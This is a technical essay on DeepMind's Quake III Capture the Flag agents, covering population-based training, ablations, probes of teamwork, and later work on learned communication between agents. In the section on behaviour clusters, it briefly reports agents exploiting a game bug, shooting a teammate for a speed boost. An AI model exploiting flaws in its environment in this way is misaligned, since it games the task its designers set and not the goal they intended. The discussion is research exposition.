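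If the blue players have ratings of 1200 and 1000, and the red players 1100 and 1050, blue leads by 50 points in total, and the formula gives it a 57% chance of winning. After many matches with different combinations of players, the program could find the individual ratings that best fit all the results. In evaluations, the rating of Bot 4, one of Quake's built-in scripted players, was fixed at 1000.

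To decide whether one agent should copy another, the program used their ratings to predict the result of a match between two copies of each. This doubles the rating difference, so a 100-point gap between two agents becomes a 200-point gap between their teams, which gives the better team a 76% chance of winning.

In the preprint, an agent probably copied its rival when the rival had at least a 70% estimated chance of winning, and the agent itself at most 30%. The 70% threshold corresponds to a gap of about 74 points under the team formula. The preprint's wording is that an agent copied the other if its own estimated chance of winning was "less than 70%". Taken literally, this would make an agent that wins 60% of the time copy a weaker rival, but the same sentence describes the copying agent as the losing one.

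The sum of ratings has no term for how well two players fit together. An agent that only attacks and one that only defends might be excellent as a pair and poor in other combinations, yet each has a single rating averaged over all its partners. The prediction used for copying would also be for a match between two attackers and two defenders. This selection favours agents that are useful with any partner, which suits ad hoc play, but it does little to preserve specialists that need a particular partner. For teammates to divide the work, it was better for each agent to learn both jobs and switch between them according to the situation.

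### The fast and slow networks

The FTW agent had two recurrent networks so that it could react to an opponent within a fraction of a second and also keep heading for the same base for half a minute. A recurrent network carries an internal state from one step to the next, so earlier observations can influence later actions.

The fast network updated at every step, and the slow network updated once every $\tau$ steps. The value of $\tau$ ranged from 5 to about 20 steps (a third of a second to 1.3 seconds), and population-based training adjusted it along with the other settings.

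At each update, the slow network produced a bell-shaped probability distribution $\mathbb{P}$ over a vector $z$, the internal quantity from which the agent computed its actions. This served as a forecast for the next $\tau$ steps. The fast network used the latest image to produce its own distribution $\mathbb{Q}$ over the same vector, and the agent drew $z$ from $\mathbb{Q}$. Training then increased

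$$\mathbb{E}_{z_t \sim \mathbb{Q}}[R_t] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\mathbb{Q}(z_t)\,\|\,\mathbb{P}(z_t)\right],$$

where $R_t$ is the discounted internal reward from step $t$ onwards. The second term, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, measures how far the fast network departs from the slow network's forecast. If both distributions have the same spread $s$ in one dimension, with centres $\mu_q$ and $\mu_p$, it equals

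$$\frac{(\mu_q - \mu_p)^2}{2s^2}.$$

The penalty is 0.5 for a departure of one standard deviation and 4.5 for a departure of three. The agent multiplied this penalty by a weight, which also evolved.

While the blue carrier's corridor is empty, the fast network can follow the slow network's forecast with almost no penalty. If a red player steps around the corner, the fast network can depart sharply from the forecast, and training will favour this if dodging or tagging brings in enough extra reward to outweigh the penalty. Responding to small flickers in the image doesn't bring in enough. The penalty should make the agent less likely to change direction every few steps, and it trains the slow network to retain whatever helps to predict the near future.

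The designers never defined what any part of $z$ meant, and the slow network did not issue commands such as "defend the base". Some earlier two-level agents did have explicit goals or skills of that kind. Jaderberg and colleagues also tried more than two levels, which made little difference.

Both networks shared an external memory, where they could write information and read it later. The design came from the differentiable neural computer, an earlier DeepMind system. An external memory can hold an old observation until it becomes useful, whereas a recurrent network alone has to fit everything it remembers into a state that it keeps rewriting.

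The agents used their memory largely to find their way. In one match on a new map, the agent at first recalled the path it had just taken. Later, in almost the same situation, it recalled entering the opposing base. By the end of training, the memories the agent read most often came from near its own base and from just outside the opponents' base, which are useful places to remember in an unfamiliar maze.

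Two side tasks helped the agents learn to interpret images. In one, called pixel control, they learned how their actions could change parts of the picture. In the other, they predicted rewards from sequences of three observations, and half of the training examples contained a reward. Both tasks let the agents keep learning during stretches of a match when nobody scored.

### From matches to network updates

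DeepMind ran 1,920 matches, which it called arenas, continuously in parallel. After every 100 steps, or 6.7 seconds of play, an arena sent each player's observations, actions and rewards to a learner, the program that updated that agent's policy. The learner updated the network after every 32 of these fragments. Over two billion steps, this comes to about 625,000 updates per agent.

Most fragments end before the results of the play are known. A fragment might show the flag carrier leaving the red base but not reaching home. The learner therefore also trained the network to estimate future internal reward, and used the estimate at the end of the fragment in place of the missing rewards. When that estimate was inaccurate, earlier actions received too much or too little credit.

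A policy could change while its matches were still running, so the learner used a correction called V-trace, which gave less weight to actions that the updated policy had become less likely to choose.

Each agent played about 450,000 matches. Because four agents shared each match, the whole population played about 3.4 million matches. At normal speed, the arenas would have taken about six days to run them. Together, the agents accumulated more than 120 years of play.

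### What the ablations isolate

Jaderberg and colleagues trained four versions of the agent with components removed for comparison, each once on indoor maps and once on outdoor maps.

| Version | Reward | Other players in training | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Match result | Copies of itself | One speed |
| Self-play with shaping | Quake's points | Copies of itself | One speed |
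| Population with shaping | Quake's points | The population | One speed |
| FTW without the slow network | Evolved weights | The population | One speed |
| Full FTW | Evolved weights | The population | Fast and slow |

The first version, which never learned to play, received a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. In DeepMind's plot, its Elo rating stays near 500, the rating of an agent that acts at random. It also trained on the two side tasks, so learning to interpret images was not enough for it to improve at the game.

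This is strong evidence against relying on the match result under these conditions. But every version used a discount factor of 0.99, which makes a reward at the end of the match worth almost nothing at its start. A run with a discount factor much closer to 1 would have tested whether this short horizon worsened the problem of the rare reward.

Quake's points were enough for the second version to learn to play, but its rating levelled off below that of the strong human players, the top fifth of the participants in DeepMind's tournament. Only the reward differed between the first two versions, so comparing them shows that frequent rewards mattered. The full FTW agent passed the average participants after about 100,000 matches and the strong ones after about 180,000, and finished with a rating near 1600.

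Moving from self-play to a population changed several things. Agents had varied teammates and opponents, matchmaking kept the games close, and weak agents could restart from stronger ones. The program could also tune the learning rate and other settings during training, unlike in the self-play runs. Any of these changes might explain an improvement. Jaderberg and colleagues argue that diverse players stabilise training, but the comparison cannot separate that benefit from better tuning. An experiment could separate them by keeping the tuning and having every agent play only with copies of itself.

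The population also trained on 30 agents' worth of experience. A single self-play agent might have needed longer training, but its rating had already levelled off, which suggests that more of the same training would not have closed the gap.

The next step replaced Quake's points with evolved weights. This also changed which events could produce a reward, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of evolution. Quake's scheme gives zero for seven of the thirteen events, including every event in which the opponents help their own side. An FTW agent started with a nonzero weight on all thirteen. It received a penalty whenever the opponents captured a flag, which earned zero under Quake's scheme.

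Part of the gain could therefore come from the extra events and their hand-chosen signs. The result supports DeepMind's reward scheme as a whole over Quake's, but it doesn't show how much the evolving weights contributed. A version with fixed weights on all thirteen events would have shown this.

The last step added the slow network, along with the divergence penalty and the vector $z$ that the two networks share. None of the five versions removes only the external memory, so the ablations do not measure how much the memory helped. The pattern of recall shows that the agent read from the memory sensibly, but an agent without it might have found another way to remember the bases.

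Jaderberg and colleagues report that the combination of components performed best in matches, and that each of the last three steps also raised the score in a simpler test of fetching flags without opponents. But they added the components in one fixed order, and the gain from a component can depend on which others are already there. We don't know how the two-speed network would have done with Quake's points, or whether evolved weights help as much when the network is already better at remembering.

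Every version of the agents trained on varied maps and learned independently. The experiment shows that independent learners with enough varied experience could learn this game to a high standard. It did not compare them with agents trained using a central critic, which might have reached the same standard in fewer matches.

### Known limits and later variants

Jaderberg and colleagues list the difficulty of keeping a population diverse as a limitation. Each replacement removes one agent's policy and leaves two near-copies of another, and the 20% alterations restore variety only slowly. If most of the population descends from one successful agent, the agents may no longer get much practice with unfamiliar teammates.

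*Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) later addressed this problem directly. The NeurIPS meta-review praised its clear formal treatment of diversity and judged its initial results positive. The reviewers also noted that it had no ablations and that it was unclear how much computation it needed compared with other methods.

Population-based training is also greedy, because it selects the agents that are winning now. If one change improves an agent's defence within 1,000 matches and another would produce a much stronger agent after 20,000, the agent with the second change may fall behind and be overwritten before its advantage appears. Similarly, a learning rate that brings quick gains can displace one that would eventually produce a stronger agent.

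The third limitation they name is noise in assigning credit over time. Internal rewards shorten the delay between an action and its feedback, but it remains unclear which of the preceding actions led to that feedback.

DeepMind extended the method to the full version of Quake III, which has more gadgets, other game modes and maps that professionals play on. In 2019 it described the first results as competitive and said the agents were starting to challenge its researchers in test matches. It also said that population-based multi-agent learning was part of the foundation of AlphaStar, its StarCraft II system.

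No independent group appears to have repeated the original Quake experiment at full scale, but smaller projects have reused parts of its training method. *Multi-Agent Training for Pommerman* (2024) applied them to a game in which players place bombs on a small grid. Five of the eight agents in its population were learning. The other three followed fixed rules and were included to keep the learners from forgetting basic skills. An agent that won less than 45% of its matches against the population could be replaced by another learner. An Elo-based system matched agents with opponents.

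Its learners also all began as copies of an agent that had already trained on a *curriculum*, a series of tasks of increasing difficulty, whereas DeepMind's Quake agents began with random networks. Much of the early learning that took the Quake agents tens of thousands of matches therefore happened before its population existed.

Simulated football offers another way to train agents with less experience. *Improving Sample Efficiency in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Simulated Football Games* (2025) builds on TiZero, a system that trains agents on ten scenarios before self-play. In each new scenario, the agents face the policy that completed the previous one. Like the evolving rewards in Quake, the scenarios set goals that a beginner can reach. They need careful design, since the jump in difficulty from the seventh scenario to the eighth turned out to be much larger than the others.

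## How the Quake III agents divided the work without messages

DeepMind's agents had no messages or assigned jobs, so two of them could split the work only by using what each saw and remembered. Jaderberg and colleagues looked for signs of this inside the trained networks, in recordings of play, and in a version of the game without opponents.

### What the networks knew

A *linear probe* tests whether the internal state of an agent's recurrent networks contains the answer to a yes-or-no question. It multiplies each number in that state by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Because the probe is so simple, it can be accurate only if the network has already done most of the processing needed to get the answer from the images.

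Jaderberg and colleagues wrote 40 questions, including "Do I have the flag?" and "Did I see my teammate recently?" They asked each question about five moments, from 20 frames earlier to 20 frames later, which made 200 features. The game engine supplied the correct answers for 4.5 million situations, and the researchers scored each probe on matches they had not used to fit it.

The score is the chance that the probe assigns a higher probability of "yes" to a situation where the answer is yes than to one where it is no, so guessing gets 50%. On whether both flags were lying away from their bases, the probe scored 91% for the FTW agent and 70% for an agent trained by self-play. The researchers also probed an untrained network as a check, because even random weights pass on some information from the image.

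During training, the agents first learned about their own base, then about the opposing base and picking up the flag, and later about tagging and their teammate's situation. This order makes sense because an agent that cannot find the flag gains little from knowing what its teammate is doing.

A network can store information in its memory that doesn't help it play. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, trained standard agents with and without memory on 37 cooperative tasks. The agents' actions depended on past observations in all 37 tasks, but memory reliably raised the score in only 16.

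### The neuron for a teammate with the flag

Jaderberg and colleagues also looked for single neurons that tracked the state of the game. They recorded 100 matches against scripted players, a total of 450,000 steps. For each feature of the game state, a program then chose the single neuron and threshold that best separated steps where the feature was true from steps where it was false. If the neuron and threshold gave the right answer more than 97% of the time, they called the neuron distinctly selective.

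The full agent had four such neurons, and the self-play agent trained on Quake's points had two. One of the four was active when the agent's teammate held the flag and inactive otherwise. After 45,000 matches, the network already represented whether the teammate held the flag, but it needed many neurons to do so. By about 200,000 matches, a single neuron was enough to represent it.

The 97% rule is easier to pass for rare events. If a teammate held the flag in 5% of steps, a neuron that never responded would still be 95% accurate.

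The agent could also work out who held the flag from the on-screen status display, without inferring it from its teammate's behaviour. In a team of two, if the flag had been stolen and the agent wasn't carrying it, its teammate was.

The researchers saw this use of the screen in another selective neuron, which responded when an opponent held a flag. They measured how much a small change in each pixel would alter the neuron's activity. In one example, the neuron was most sensitive first to the opposing flag carrier, then to both opponents, and then to the on-screen status display once the agent's team had tagged the carrier and recovered the flag.

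Knowing that a teammate has the flag helps agents divide the work, because there is no second flag to steal until the first is captured or returned. But Jaderberg and colleagues did not report the effect of forcing the neuron on or off. If forcing it on made the agent stop hunting for the flag, that would show the agent relied on the neuron.

### Thirty-two behaviours from two-second clips

To study behaviour, the researchers cut matches into two-second clips of 30 steps each. They described each step with 56 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the teammate was visible, which kind of room the agent was in, and who held each flag. A neural network learned to compress each clip into 128 numbers and rebuild the description from them. A standard clustering method then sorted 400,000 compressed clips into 32 groups.

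The researchers chose the number 32 and named the groups after looking at what they contained. Some were mundane, such as waiting to respawn or crossing an empty room. Three matter most for teamwork:

- **Home base defence:** the agent stays near its own flag.
- **Opponent base camping:** the agent waits in the opposing base for the flag to reappear.
- **Teammate following:** the agent stays close to its teammate, for instance while the teammate carries the flag.

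The New York Times' *DeepMind Can Now Beat Us at Multiplayer Games, Too* (2019) describes agents racing to the opposing base when a teammate was about to score. This camping works because a captured flag immediately reappears at its own base. Of the trained agents that Jaderberg and colleagues compared, only those with the slow network camped this way.

Clustering can find only behavior that the 56 facts describe. According to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Is Learning Teamwork by Dominating in Multiplayer Video Games*, the agents also discovered a bug in which shooting a teammate in the back gave a speed boost. This is a kind of joint tactic, but none of the 56 facts describes an agent shooting its teammate.

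Two seconds is also too short to reveal a lasting role. If a pair of agents spends 20% of its time defending, each may defend for 20% of the match, or one may defend for 40% and the other never. The published frequencies, averaged over many matches, do not distinguish these cases.

### Why following rose and faded

Camping appeared early in training. Following became very common midway through and then mostly disappeared, while base defence became more common towards the end. DeepMind attributes the decline of following to the agents learning to cooperate "in a more complementary manner".

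An agent that follows the flag carrier can tag pursuers and pick up the flag if the carrier drops it. But it leaves the home base empty, and if the opponents take the flag there, the carrier cannot score on arriving home. This drawback grew as the agents' internal rewards changed, because the weight on picking up a flag fell and the penalty for an opposing capture doubled.

The timing is consistent with the new rewards causing the change, but doesn't prove it. The agents' policies were also improving, and agents that had become good at finding their way through a maze may have had less need to follow a teammate. Training a population with the reward weights frozen at their midway values would help settle this. If following still faded, the changing rewards would not be needed to explain it.

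A similar sequence occurred in simulated football. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2019) used DeepMind's population method to train two-player teams. At first both teammates chased the ball, and the evolving penalty for conceding a goal fell towards zero. Later the teammates spread out, the penalty rose again, and passes of more than ten metres became more common. The Quake sequence is therefore less likely to have been an accident of one training run, although both experiments came from the same laboratory and shared much of their method.

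Jaderberg and colleagues compared how often humans and the Quake agents showed each of the 32 behaviours. The agents were most similar to humans at 200,000 matches, less than halfway through training.

### Fetching flags with no opponents

In the fetch test, two copies of the same agent carried flags back to their base on new indoor maps with no opponents. Jaderberg and colleagues ran ten thousand matches.

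| Agent | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Self-play with Quake's points | 9 |
| Quake's scripted bots | 14 |
| Population with Quake's points | 14 |
| FTW without the slow network | 23 |
| Full FTW | 37 |
| FTW without the slow network, trained only on fetch | 30 |
| Full FTW, trained only on fetch | 44 |

The slow network added 14 flags whether the agents had trained on Capture the Flag or on fetch. The full agent, which had never trained on fetch, beat the fetch specialist that lacked a slow network. Jaderberg and colleagues credit a coordination strategy that only the full agent learned.

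Two runners can score twice as often by taking turns as by staying together. Suppose the run between the bases takes $d$ seconds each way. A lone runner scores once every $2d$ seconds, and two runners who stay together score no faster because there is only one flag to carry. If one runs out while the other carries the flag home, the first reaches the enemy base just as the flag reappears there, and the pair scores every $d$ seconds.

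However, faster navigation also raises the score. A pair can capture 37 flags in a five-minute match by taking turns with runs of about eight seconds, or by staying together with runs of about four. The bots had the complete map and still scored only 14, which suggests that navigation is only part of the problem.

Testing one agent alone would separate the two explanations. If a pair scored twice as much as the single agent, the two players would be taking turns almost perfectly, whereas a similar score would mean the second player added nothing. The published table has no score for a single agent, so the result of 37 shows that the pair was efficient but not how much of that efficiency came from coordination.

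### The dispute over whether this was teamwork

Mark Riedl, an AI researcher at Georgia Tech, told The New York Times that the agents were not really collaborating. He said they responded to events in the game rather than trading messages as human players do. Max Jaderberg declined to define teamwork but pointed to camping, which he said is possible only if an agent relies on its teammates.

If collaboration requires messages, Riedl is right by definition. But a teammate's actions are also events in the game, so an agent can coordinate by responding to them. Camping is not conclusive evidence of coordination, because an agent could learn the rule "if the flag is missing, wait here" without distinguishing a flag its teammate is carrying from one dropped in a corridor. The rule would work because of the teammate's actions, even if the agent ignored them.

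Better evidence that the agents divided roles would be lasting differences between teammates, behaviour that depends on what the teammate does, or worse performance when someone replaces a teammate.

### Lasting differences between teammates

There are two common ways to measure differences, and they can give opposite answers. *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, a 2024 paper, uses *System Neural Diversity*, which compares how teammates would act on the same observation. For two agents it is

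$$\mathrm{SND} = \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{o \in O} W_2\big(\pi_1(o), \pi_2(o)\big),$$

where $O$ is a set of test observations and $W_2$ measures the distance between the two agents' action probabilities. Two copies of one policy always score zero. The pairs in the fetch test were copies, so any division of work between them came from their different positions and memories, not from different policies.

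The other approach compares what the agents did. *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability* (2025) uses the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which is zero when all teammates perform the same actions in the same proportions. If one player attacks 80% of the time and defends 20%, and the other does the reverse, the divergence is about 0.28 bits out of a possible 1. If they swap jobs at half-time, their totals become equal and the divergence over the whole match falls to zero, so temporary roles have to be measured over shorter periods.

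Jaderberg and colleagues published neither kind of comparison between teammates, so their study doesn't establish lasting roles. Their training method favoured agents that were useful to any partner, which fits better with temporary roles that depend on who is nearest to which flag.

Identical networks can take on different jobs. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a language model that learned from team rewards which jobs to give to copies of itself. In software engineering tasks, the share of building roles fell by 25.8 percentage points, while checking roles rose by 13.5 points and lead roles by 11.5. Unlike the Quake agents, these copies received explicit assignments.

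A team's score is a poor guide to its roles. In *MEAL* (2025), agents trained with one method on a series of cooking tasks lost little performance on earlier tasks (0.06 on the paper's forgetting scale) but much more of their division of roles (0.28). The score counts a soup the same whichever agent delivers it. Clear roles also may not raise the score. In *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026), teams of language models solved mathematics problems with and without role instructions. Every agent gave its own final answer in at most 12% of first rounds with the instructions and at least 85% without them, but the teams with roles did not produce better first answers.

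### Dependence on what the teammate does

The most direct way to test whether an agent's actions depend on its teammate is to change only the teammate. In football, Liu and colleagues replaced the teammate's position in an agent's observation with ten alternatives and measured how much the agent's action probabilities changed. The teammate's position came to affect those probabilities more than either opponent's position did. They could use this method only on an agent without recurrent memory, because a changed observation would not match the contents of a recurrent agent's memory.

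In one staged scene, a player had the ball, two opponents stood in front, and a teammate waited on the left or the right. Early in training, in 100 trials on each side, the player made no passes to one side and 31 to the other. Late in training, it made 76 and 56 passes, respectively.

The Quake agents learned about the flag before they learned about their teammate, and attention to teammates also came late in simulated football. *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021) reports that after about five hours of training, changing the ball's position affected an agent's policy 40 times as much as changing the teammate's position. The influence of other players then grew, and one player would go for the ball while the other often ran upfield for a pass.

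The Quake agents' behavior probably depended on what their teammates were doing, but this has not been proven. The selective neuron shows that the agent encoded one important fact about its teammate, and the camping and fetch scores are what we would expect if it acted on such facts. The missing experiment would put an agent in the same corridor with the same memories, with its teammate guarding the base in some trials and the base empty in others, and compare how often it turned back.

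Where researchers cannot intervene, they can look for statistical traces. Tessera and colleagues measure whether one agent's past helps to predict another's next action, beyond what the second agent's own past already predicts:

$$\mathrm{DAI}_{i \to j} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} I\big(\tau^i_{t-1};\, A^j_t \,\big|\, \tau^j_{t-1}\big).$$

Here $\tau^i_{t-1}$ is everything agent $i$ has seen and done before step $t$, $A^j_t$ is agent $j$'s action, $T$ is the length of the episode, and $I$ is the information that $\tau^i_{t-1}$ gives about $A^j_t$. In a test where agents had to cover separate landmarks without messages, one agent's past accounted for about 12% of the remaining uncertainty about another's actions. The figure was only a little higher, at over 15%, in a task where a speaker guided a listener through a message channel, so teammates can evidently influence each other a good deal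 without messages.

This kind of influence over time appeared in 30 of the 37 tasks. A separate measure of coupling between actions at the same moment was positive in 24 tasks, but it cannot distinguish fixed roles from other rigid habits. Both measures had a low threshold, since a task counted if the value for just one agent under one training method exceeded the average for shuffled data. Some teams could pass by chance, so passing is weaker evidence than failing.

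Statistical dependence can also arise without coordination. If one blue player sees a thief and the other sees the same thief a second later, the first player's history helps predict the second player's turn, though neither has reacted to the other. *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) proposes finding groups of agents by the information their internal states share, but cautions that this measure is also observational. The internal states of two Quake teammates would share information simply because both screens show the flags' status.

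Such checks are still better than relying on scores. Barton, Waytowich and Asher (2018), in *Coordination-driven learning in multi-agent problem spaces*, report that some trained agents influenced each other's actions about as much as agents programmed to act independently. These trained agents had improved at the task without measurably coordinating more.

### What happens when a teammate changes

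Two agents that have developed habits only they share should do worse when one of them is replaced. Researchers test this with *cross-play*, in which agents from separate training runs play together. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) uses cross-play in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, and also tests whether an agent can predict its partner's next move.

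In DeepMind's evaluation matches, the FTW agents did well even when teamed with other kinds of agents, so they didn't need a particular partner. They could still have had roles, because an agent that defends whenever its teammate attacks can do so with anyone. The published results don't compare familiar and unfamiliar partners of equal skill, so we cannot tell whether changing partners weakened the team.

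Changing the partner in the middle of a game is more revealing. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained Overcooked agents with partners that were fast at some jobs and slow at others, and let the agent choose its partner's job. Halfway through a test, the researchers replaced a partner that prepared ingredients quickly with one that served quickly. The agent moved the new partner to serving, and soup production recovered.

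Linear probes could decode the partner's speed from the agent's memory, and they grew more accurate as the game went on. No display showed this speed, so the agent must have learned it from experience. This is stronger evidence that an agent models its partner than the Quake flag neuron is. Agents that could not choose their partner's job stored much less information about the partner's abilities. The Quake agents could not direct their teammates either, so there is reason to doubt that they formed detailed models of those teammates.

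However, agents did not need to see their partner. In another experiment, agents that saw only their own square of the kitchen averaged 9.43 soups with new partners of varying competence, compared with 5.8 for agents trained with a single partner and 1.08 for agents without memory. A Quake agent whose teammate is usually out of sight might learn about it in a similar way, from how often flags reach their base. If so, replacing a strong attacker mid-match with one that rarely leaves its base should make a defending teammate start to attack.

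## Experiments with learned message channels

With a message channel, a Quake agent could tell the teammate guarding their base that it had stopped attacking. But the channel's symbols or numbers have no meaning at the start of training. A sender gains nothing from an informative message until the receiver responds to it correctly, which the receiver has no incentive to learn while messages are uninformative.

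DeepMind's agents never faced this problem, so the evidence on how agents can solve it comes from other games, most far simpler than a shooter.

### Messages that carry training gradients

*Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) compared two ways for agents to learn a code. In reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), an agent treats each message as one more action and learns by trial and error which messages lead to reward. In differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), the sender also learns from the receiver's mistakes.

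They explain the difference with a small two-player game. The sender sees a random digit $s_1$ and the receiver sees another, $s_2$, both either 0 or 1. The receiver then picks an action $a$, which is 1 or 2, and the team's reward is

$$r = (-1)^{s_1 + s_2 + a}.$$

The reward is 1 if the sum is even and −1 if it is odd, so the receiver cannot choose well without knowing $s_1$. Until the players share a code, the receiver is right half the time whatever the sender transmits. The average reward is therefore zero for every message, which gives a RIAL sender no basis for choosing between them.

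In DIAL, the message $m$ is a real number during training, and it passes straight from the sender's network into the receiver's. The receiver predicts the reward for its action, and the training program measures the error $L$ of that prediction. It then works out how a slightly different message would have changed the error and adjusts the sender's weights $\theta$ accordingly:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial m} \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial \theta}.$$

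This gradient depends on what the receiver saw and did in each case, so it does not cancel out between wins and losses as the reward does.

During play the agents can send only single bits, so a positive number becomes 1 and any other number becomes 0. To prepare for this, the training program adds random noise to each message and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The noise distorts middle values most, so the sender learns to use extreme values, which keep their meaning when rounded to a bit.

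One test of RIAL and DIAL was a riddle about prisoners. Each day a random prisoner visits a room with a light switch and sees how the last visitor left it. The switch is therefore a one-bit channel. Any visitor may declare that every prisoner has visited the room, and the group wins if this is true and loses otherwise. With three prisoners, both methods found the best strategy within 5,000 games, and DIAL was faster when all prisoners shared a network. With four, DIAL with a shared network did best, while RIAL with separate networks did no better than agents that could not communicate.

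In another test, each of two agents saw a handwritten digit and had to name the other's digit after exchanging four one-bit messages. DIAL learned a binary code for the ten digits, but RIAL failed.

DIAL requires a training program that connects the agents' networks, so adding it to DeepMind's independent Quake learners would have meant changing how they trained. The technique is still in use. *Learning Communication Skills in Multi-task Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains messages with gradients from the receivers and adds a network that predicts actions from the messages.

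### Averaging everybody's messages

CommNet extends the idea to larger teams. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, gave each agent $j$ in a team of $J$ the average of its teammates' internal states $h$:

$$c_j = \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{j' \neq j} h_{j'}.$$

Agents can repeat this exchange several times before acting. Gradients pass through the average, so the agents learn both what to put into it and how to use it.

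In the simplest test, the program drew five agents at random from a pool of 500, and each had to pull a different lever out of five, knowing only its own identity number. CommNet agents trained by reinforcement learning covered 94% of the levers on average, compared with 59% for agents without messages. Choosing levers at random would cover about 67%, so the agents without messages were a weak baseline, but no rule without messages could come close to 94%.

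Their traffic test was closer to a team game. Up to ten cars crossed a junction, each seeing only the squares next to it, and a run failed if any cars collided. With the best type of network, messages cut the failure rate from 9.4% to 1.6%. Messages helped more as the cars' vision shrank, and cars that could see no others still succeeded 90% of the time by using them. On a harder map with four junctions, the failure rate fell only from 26.9% to 22.5%. Results there varied by about six points between training runs, so the improvement could be chance.

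Averaging dilutes urgent messages. If one of ten cars has urgent news, its message makes up only a ninth of the average each other car receives. The agents partly compensated by sending many vectors close to zero, which interfered less with the other messages.

BiCNet links agents in a fixed order instead of averaging their messages. In *Multiagent Bidirectionally-Coordinated Nets* (Peng, Wen and colleagues, 2017), a recurrent network passes information up and down a line of StarCraft units before they act. A unit's place in the line can settle ties, such as which of two units should attack first. The units learned to concentrate their fire without wasting shots on a dying enemy. But every unit also received a shared observation, so the channel served more to coordinate choices than to reveal what a teammate could not see.

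### Addressing messages with attention

A player at bombsite A needs different news from a player at bombsite B. Das, Gervet and colleagues (2018), in *TarMAC*, let each receiver weight the incoming messages by relevance. A message from agent $i$ has two parts, a signature $k_i$ that describes whom it might concern and a value $v_i$ that holds the content. Receiver $j$ produces a query $q_j$, which describes what it currently needs. The weight on each message and the combined input are

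$$\alpha_{ji} = \frac{\exp\left(q_j \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{n} \exp\left(q_j \cdot k_n / \sqrt{d}\right)}, \qquad c_j = \sum_i \alpha_{ji}\, v_i,$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in a signature. Das and colleagues used 16 entries, but four are enough for an example.

Suppose a Counter-Terrorist needs information about site A and has the query $(2,0,0,0)$. A teammate near site A sends the signature $(2,0,0,0)$, and another near site B sends $(0,2,0,0)$. TarMAC also includes the player's own message, which has the signature $(1,0,0,0)$. Let each message's value be a single number.

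| Message from | $q \cdot k$ | Divided by $\sqrt{4}$ | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teammate near site A | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | 10 |
| Teammate near site B | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | −10 |
| The player itself | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | 0 |

The combined input is about 5.8, and most of it comes from the site A message. A plain average of the two teammates' values would have been zero, because the values cancel out.

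The signatures' meanings develop from the team's reward, without anyone assigning them, because gradients pass through the whole calculation. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) still uses TarMAC as an example of targeted communication.

Attention helped when teammates had different goals. In one test, four agents searched a large grid of coloured shapes, each seeing only a small patch. When all four were looking for red, TarMAC and plain averaging both succeeded 89.5% of the time. When two were looking for red, one for green and one for blue, TarMAC succeeded 85.8% of the time, compared with 82.4% for plain averaging and 69.1% for agents without messages.

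### First-person navigation in House3D

Das and colleagues also tested TarMAC in House3D, a simulator of furnished homes. This was their closest test to a shooter, since the agents saw only first-person images and had no map. Four agents started at random places in a house and had to find the fireplace. They received rewards for getting closer, and an attempt succeeded if all four finished within half a metre of the fireplace in at most 500 steps.

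| Team | Success rate | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 62.1% ± 5.3 | 186.5 |
| Averaged messages | 64.3% ± 2.3 | 101.3 |
| TarMAC | 68.9% ± 1.1 | 82.5 |

The ± figures are standard errors over five training runs. TarMAC's success rate is 6.8 points higher than without communication, but this difference is only about 1.3 times the combined standard error, so it might be due to chance.

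The difference in speed is much larger. The comparison is fair because Das and colleagues trained the silent team separately with the same reward. However, the step counts have no error ranges. They also appear to leave out failed attempts, since if 31% of TarMAC's attempts had run to 500 steps, its average would have been above 155.

Even if the speed gain is real, the task lacks most of what makes Capture the Flag hard. The fireplace doesn't move, nobody interferes, and all four agents want the same information. An agent that finds the fireplace can help the other three by reporting its location, whereas a report of a flag thief's location is out of date within seconds.

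### Learning when to stay silent

Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018), in *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, added a gate to CommNet and called the result IC3Net. At each step $t$, every agent chooses a gate value $g$ of 1 to transmit or 0 to stay silent. Each agent then receives

$$c_j^{t+1} = \frac{1}{J-1}\, C \sum_{j' \neq j} g_{j'}^{t+1}\, h_{j'}^{t+1},$$

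where $C$ is a learned matrix. The content of messages can learn from gradients, as in CommNet, but a yes-or-no choice has no useful gradient, so the agents learn the gate by trial and error. Each agent also receives its own reward instead of the team's average.

They tested the gate in a game where predators with limited vision search a grid for a motionless prey. The prey shared the predators' channel and earned a small reward for every step before a predator found it. Its only real choice was whether to transmit. At first it gave itself away, but it learned to stay silent in every version of the game.

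When the predators communicated depended on how they were rewarded. When each predator's reward grew as others reached the prey, they transmitted almost constantly. When they had to split the reward, they sometimes communicated during the search but stopped once they had reached the prey, since another arrival would reduce their share.

Singh and colleagues also report better results for IC3Net than for CommNet, but the gate does not explain all of the improvement. In a traffic test where cars could not see each other, IC3Net succeeded 89.3% of the time on the medium map and CommNet 54.3%. The researchers had fixed the gate open for this test, so the improvement must have come from the individual rewards, which make it easier to tell whose actions mattered.

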